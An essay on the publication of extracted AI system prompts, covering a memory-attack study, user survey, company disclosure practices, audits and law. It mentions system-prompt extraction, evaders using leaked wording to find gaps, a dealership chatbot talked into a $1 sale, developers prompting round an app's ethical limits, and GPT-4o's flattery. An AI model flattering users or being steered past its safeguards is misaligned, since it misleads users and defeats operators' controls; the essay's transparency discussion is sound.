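*Hidden in Memory* (2026), a security study of assistants that remember things between conversations, gave models system prompts from Johnson's archive to recreate realistic conditions. The prompt for Gemini 3.1 Pro came mainly from the archive, and the one for Claude Sonnet 4.6 came mainly from the archive's file for a different model, Opus 4.6. The researchers checked the Claude prompt against text extracted from Sonnet 4.6 and against Anthropic's published prompts.

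To save money, they then cut most of the tool sections unrelated to memory. After comparing the full and shortened versions on Sonnet 4.6, they judged the shorter one an adequate substitute for their purpose. This result is useful to anyone experimenting with these very long files, but only for attacks on memory. A study of web search or copyright would have to keep the sections they removed.

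## Should extracted system prompts be published?

For the major chatbots, the case for publishing extracted prompts is stronger than the case against it. Companies make promises about these prompts that outsiders can't otherwise check, and people with a strong reason to read them can often extract them anyway. The case is weaker for small applications that other businesses build on the same models, because their prompts may contain a password or be the main safeguard. Official publication would be much better than extraction, and if companies released their full prompts with dates, collectors like Johnson would have little left to extract.

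### Rules that users can't see

In September 2026, the published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 gained a rule against reproducing song lyrics. It applies even when someone pastes in the lines one at a time and says the song is their own. A songwriter whose request is refused can't easily tell whether the refusal comes from a written rule or a quirk of the model. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found the rule by comparing the new prompt with the previous one. He also noticed that Anthropic had added it within days of news that two music publishers were suing the company, and he doubted that the timing was a coincidence.

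Willison could do this because Anthropic publishes the text. When OpenAI corrected an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, he had to compare prompts that Pliny the Prompter had extracted. Willison wrote that he wished OpenAI would publish its prompts as Anthropic does, so that such tricks would be unnecessary. He also wants the prompts because they serve as a missing manual for the products.

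Extracted prompts also help outsiders check what companies say about their products. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* commits the company never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Slanted answers alone wouldn't show that OpenAI had broken this commitment, because the slant could come from training. Outsiders would also need to see the system message. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds significant gaps in the evidence on whether models follow their published specifications. Extracted prompts can fill a small part of those gaps.

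Finally, a system prompt is a poor place for secrets because the product will repeat it to users. In July 2025 Willison observed that OpenAI mostly didn't seem to be trying to stop people from revealing its prompts. Hiding a prompt mainly keeps it from ordinary users, since attackers and competitors have much more reason to make the effort to extract it. Still, a public archive makes prompts available to people who could not have extracted them.

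### The survey of 109 users

Neumann and colleagues surveyed users about what they wanted. The survey introduced system prompts with real examples from Anthropic and xAI, then asked about their benefits and risks, and then about transparency and control. The researchers excluded one of the 110 people who completed it because that person had answered entirely in French.

| Question | Answer | Share |
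|---|---|---|
| Do you want transparency about system prompts? | Yes, definitely | 67.9% |
| | In certain situations | 21.1% |
| | No | 11.0% |
| Do you want influence over them? | Yes, in some form | 78.9% |
| | No, but I want to know how they are designed | 8.3% |
| | No | 12.8% |

Only 8.3 percent of respondents wanted to edit the prompt without restrictions, while 20.2 percent wanted to set it according to their preferences and 14.7 percent wanted to pick from ready-made options. The most popular form of disclosure was the complete prompt, at 27.0 percent, followed by a summary, at 22.8 percent.

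Lin and colleagues overstate the survey when they cite it as showing that nearly 90 percent of users demand greater transparency. About a fifth of the respondents wanted it only in some situations, such as when a chatbot gives legal or medical advice. The respondents were also keen users, with 44.0 percent using AI at least daily, and it is easy to say yes to more information in a survey. The questions were about disclosure in general, so the answers don't show that people approve of leaks.

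Most respondents wanted transparency, even though 72.5 percent accepted security risks as a valid argument against it and 57 percent said the same of the potential for misuse.

When respondents chose particular topics to see, only 7.6 percent of the choices were for technical instructions about operation and tools, the lowest share of any topic. This weakens the case for the archive, because tool text is most of what extraction adds to Anthropic's published prompts. Willison, however, considers the tool descriptions arguably more important than the published text for getting the most out of Claude. The unpublished sections can also contain rules that affect ordinary users, who may care less about how to call a search tool. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about its ability to end a conversation, it described rules that were missing from the published prompt and attributed them to a separate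 block of instructions.

### The objections

Knowing the exact wording of a chatbot's rules helps someone trying to evade them. They can look for gaps, or copy the prompt into a test setup and practise where the company is less likely to notice. The security researchers who studied attacks on assistants' memory used prompts from the archive in much the same way, for legitimate purposes.

Anthropic has published the safety instructions in its chat prompts since 2024, which suggests that it finds the risk of attackers reading them tolerable. Training and separate filters still work after someone has read the prompt. Anthropic's practice is a better defense of publication than the usual argument that attackers can extract the prompt themselves, since only capable attackers can do that.

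A small business may have no such backup. Lin and colleagues mention a car dealership's chatbot that agreed to sell a $76,000 vehicle for $1, and they blame missing constraints. If a business relies on its prompt to prevent such mistakes, publishing it helps people find what the business forgot to forbid. The public also learns much less from a dealership's prompt than from ChatGPT's.

Companies can also lose valuable work when their prompts are published. OpenAI said it wrote the instructions for ChatGPT's study mode with teachers, scientists and education experts, and Willison remarked that the company had built an entirely new feature from a system prompt. A competitor could copy much of that work for free. Keeping the text out of an archive offers limited protection, because the competitor could extract it directly. But the loss is real, and collectors have a weaker case for publishing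 study-mode instructions than for publishing a rule about politics.

The risk of exposing credentials depends on the product. A June 2026 measurement found access secrets in 1.6 percent of leaked application prompts, but it covered third-party applications, not the major chatbots. Extraction can also introduce personal data. When Neumann and colleagues cleaned the prompts they had collected, they found limited personal information left over from extraction attempts, such as a username and a city. Maintainers need to remove credentials and personal data before uploading a file, because anything deleted from the current version on GitHub remains in earlier commits.

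The last objection is that people will mistake false or partial texts for facts. Even a genuine prompt can mislead. The old GPT-4o prompt included the instruction to "match the user's vibe", which looked like an obvious explanation for the model's flattery. OpenAI later said the phrase had not caused the problem, and other observers reported that it had been there much longer, according to Willison.

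This is a good reason to label files carefully with the product, the date and any known gaps, but it does little to justify secrecy. OpenAI could settle many disputes about alleged leaks by publishing the real prompt. If it denies a leak without publishing the text, users have to take its word.

### What companies publish now

Companies differ in which products they are open about. The table draws on the comparison *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) and the *AI Safety Index* (2026), both by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It also uses Anthropic's documentation and Willison's posts on coding agents.

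| Company | Chatbot's prompt | Coding agent's prompt | Detailed public description of intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Core text | Unpublished | Yes |
| OpenAI | Unpublished | Public | Yes |
| Google | Unpublished | Public | No |
| xAI | On GitHub | – | No |

Anthropic is more open than OpenAI and Google about its chatbot but less open about its coding agent. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are open source, so anyone can read their main instructions.

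Anthropic says it publishes only one version of the core chat prompt for its current models, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with web search turned on use unpublished versions. This may explain some of the differences between published and extracted Claude prompts that the missing tool text doesn't.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* says the company provides transparency "primarily through this Model Spec", and promises further transparency when OpenAI significantly changes a model's behaviour by other means, such as system messages. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, still calls the document its public description of how it wants its models to behave. UCSF's university guide, *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, lists security and misuse among the reasons OpenAI keeps its system instructions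 private. Readers can use the Model Spec to judge whether an answer fits OpenAI's stated principles, but not to find out what ChatGPT's prompt contained on a particular day.

Willison seems to have overlooked xAI when he said in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major lab publishing its chat prompts. xAI says its public grok-prompts repository contains prompts for its chat assistant and its bot on X. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found prompts there for Grok 4 on the Grok website and X, among other products. The institute reported that xAI had started publishing after two incidents involving unauthorised changes to the prompt.

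Willison had criticised the repository's gaps in July 2025, so he knew about it. Perhaps he no longer considered it reliable, or didn't count xAI as a major lab. But xAI had published chat prompts, so "only" needs a qualification. Anthropic's record is still better, given those gaps.

### Between secrecy and full publication

Anthropic publishes only part of its system prompts, which lets users read the general rules on style and safety but not the rules for search, memory or other features. A company could publish those rules too and withhold only the details that would expose a security weakness, but outsiders would have to trust its judgement about what to leave out.

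Dated change logs take little work to produce and are very useful. Anthropic keeps old versions of its prompts online, and Willison has turned them into a history that shows what changed between models and when. A log can't prove that the product uses the text in it. In July 2025 Willison suggested that xAI update its repository automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt, which would at least make it harder to forget a change. Independent extraction would still be a useful check on the company.

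Companies can also disclose prompts to governments. Neumann and colleagues note that some jurisdictions require AI vendors to disclose system prompts for compliance. A government buyer could then check the prompt in the product it is paying for, but the public version may have a different prompt.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by asking signatories to include the system prompt in the report on each model that they send to the EU's AI Office. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral as signatories. xAI signed the safety chapter, which contains this measure, and Meta declined to sign. OpenAI and Google don't show users their system prompts, but they have agreed to show them to a regulator, which can compare them with the companies' promises.

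Lin and colleagues propose confidential audits. Before release, developers would submit their prompts to independent auditors, who would check for problems such as manipulation, conflicts of interest and missing safeguards. Prompts that passed could receive a certificate, and developers whose prompts failed would get a detailed report and advice on fixing them. The public could see which products were certified without seeing the prompts.

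Having auditors certify prompts would suit small applications, whose owners have better reasons for secrecy and whose prompts few outsiders would read. It would be a weaker substitute for publication by the major labs. xAI changed one Grok prompt three times in a week in July 2025, so a certificate issued before release could soon be out of date. Auditors would also need to review later changes and confirm that the certified text was the one in use.

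A certificate would also hide disagreements about what counts as harmful. Lin and colleagues' experts set some instructions aside as borderline, and readers can dispute those decisions only because the prompts leaked.

### The law

Copyright protects original wording but not the ideas or methods it expresses. A prompt of many thousands of words probably qualifies, while a line giving the date does not. Under US law, quoting a few sentences to criticise them is much easier to defend as fair use than posting the whole text, as the archive usually does. Some of the texts come with permission to copy. xAI released its Grok prompts under an open-source licence, according to the Future of Life Institute, and Google did the same with the code of Gemini CLI.

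A trade secret must have value because it is secret, and its owner must take reasonable steps to protect it. A prompt that its company has published can't meet that test. If the prompt was extracted instead, the company would have to explain why text that its product repeats to customers was still secret. How someone obtained the prompt also matters, since US law generally allows reverse engineering but not theft or deception.

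The 2025 complaint in OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical raises this issue in a dispute between two competing medical AI companies. It gives only one side's allegations, and a case between competitors is a poor guide to how a court would treat a public archive.

Terms of service are a contract between a company and its account holders. The company may be able to close the account of someone who breaks the terms by extracting a prompt, but someone who only reads the file on GitHub usually has no contract with the company.

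Lin and colleagues describe a criminal case in which a Shanghai court sent two developers to prison. The court found that they had written and modified system prompts to get around the ethical limits of an AI companion app, which then produced prohibited content for profit. Because the case concerned people who wrote harmful instructions, it does not establish whether others may publish a prompt, but it shows that a prompt can be important evidence of what a developer intended.

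Copyright owners can ask GitHub to remove material. The takedowns that followed the leak of Claude Code's source code in March 2026 concerned software, which copyright clearly protects. They are weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat prompts that its models had repeated to users, and are irrelevant to the prompts it published itself. Johnson's archive was still online in late October 2026, though a company could have complained or had a single file removed.
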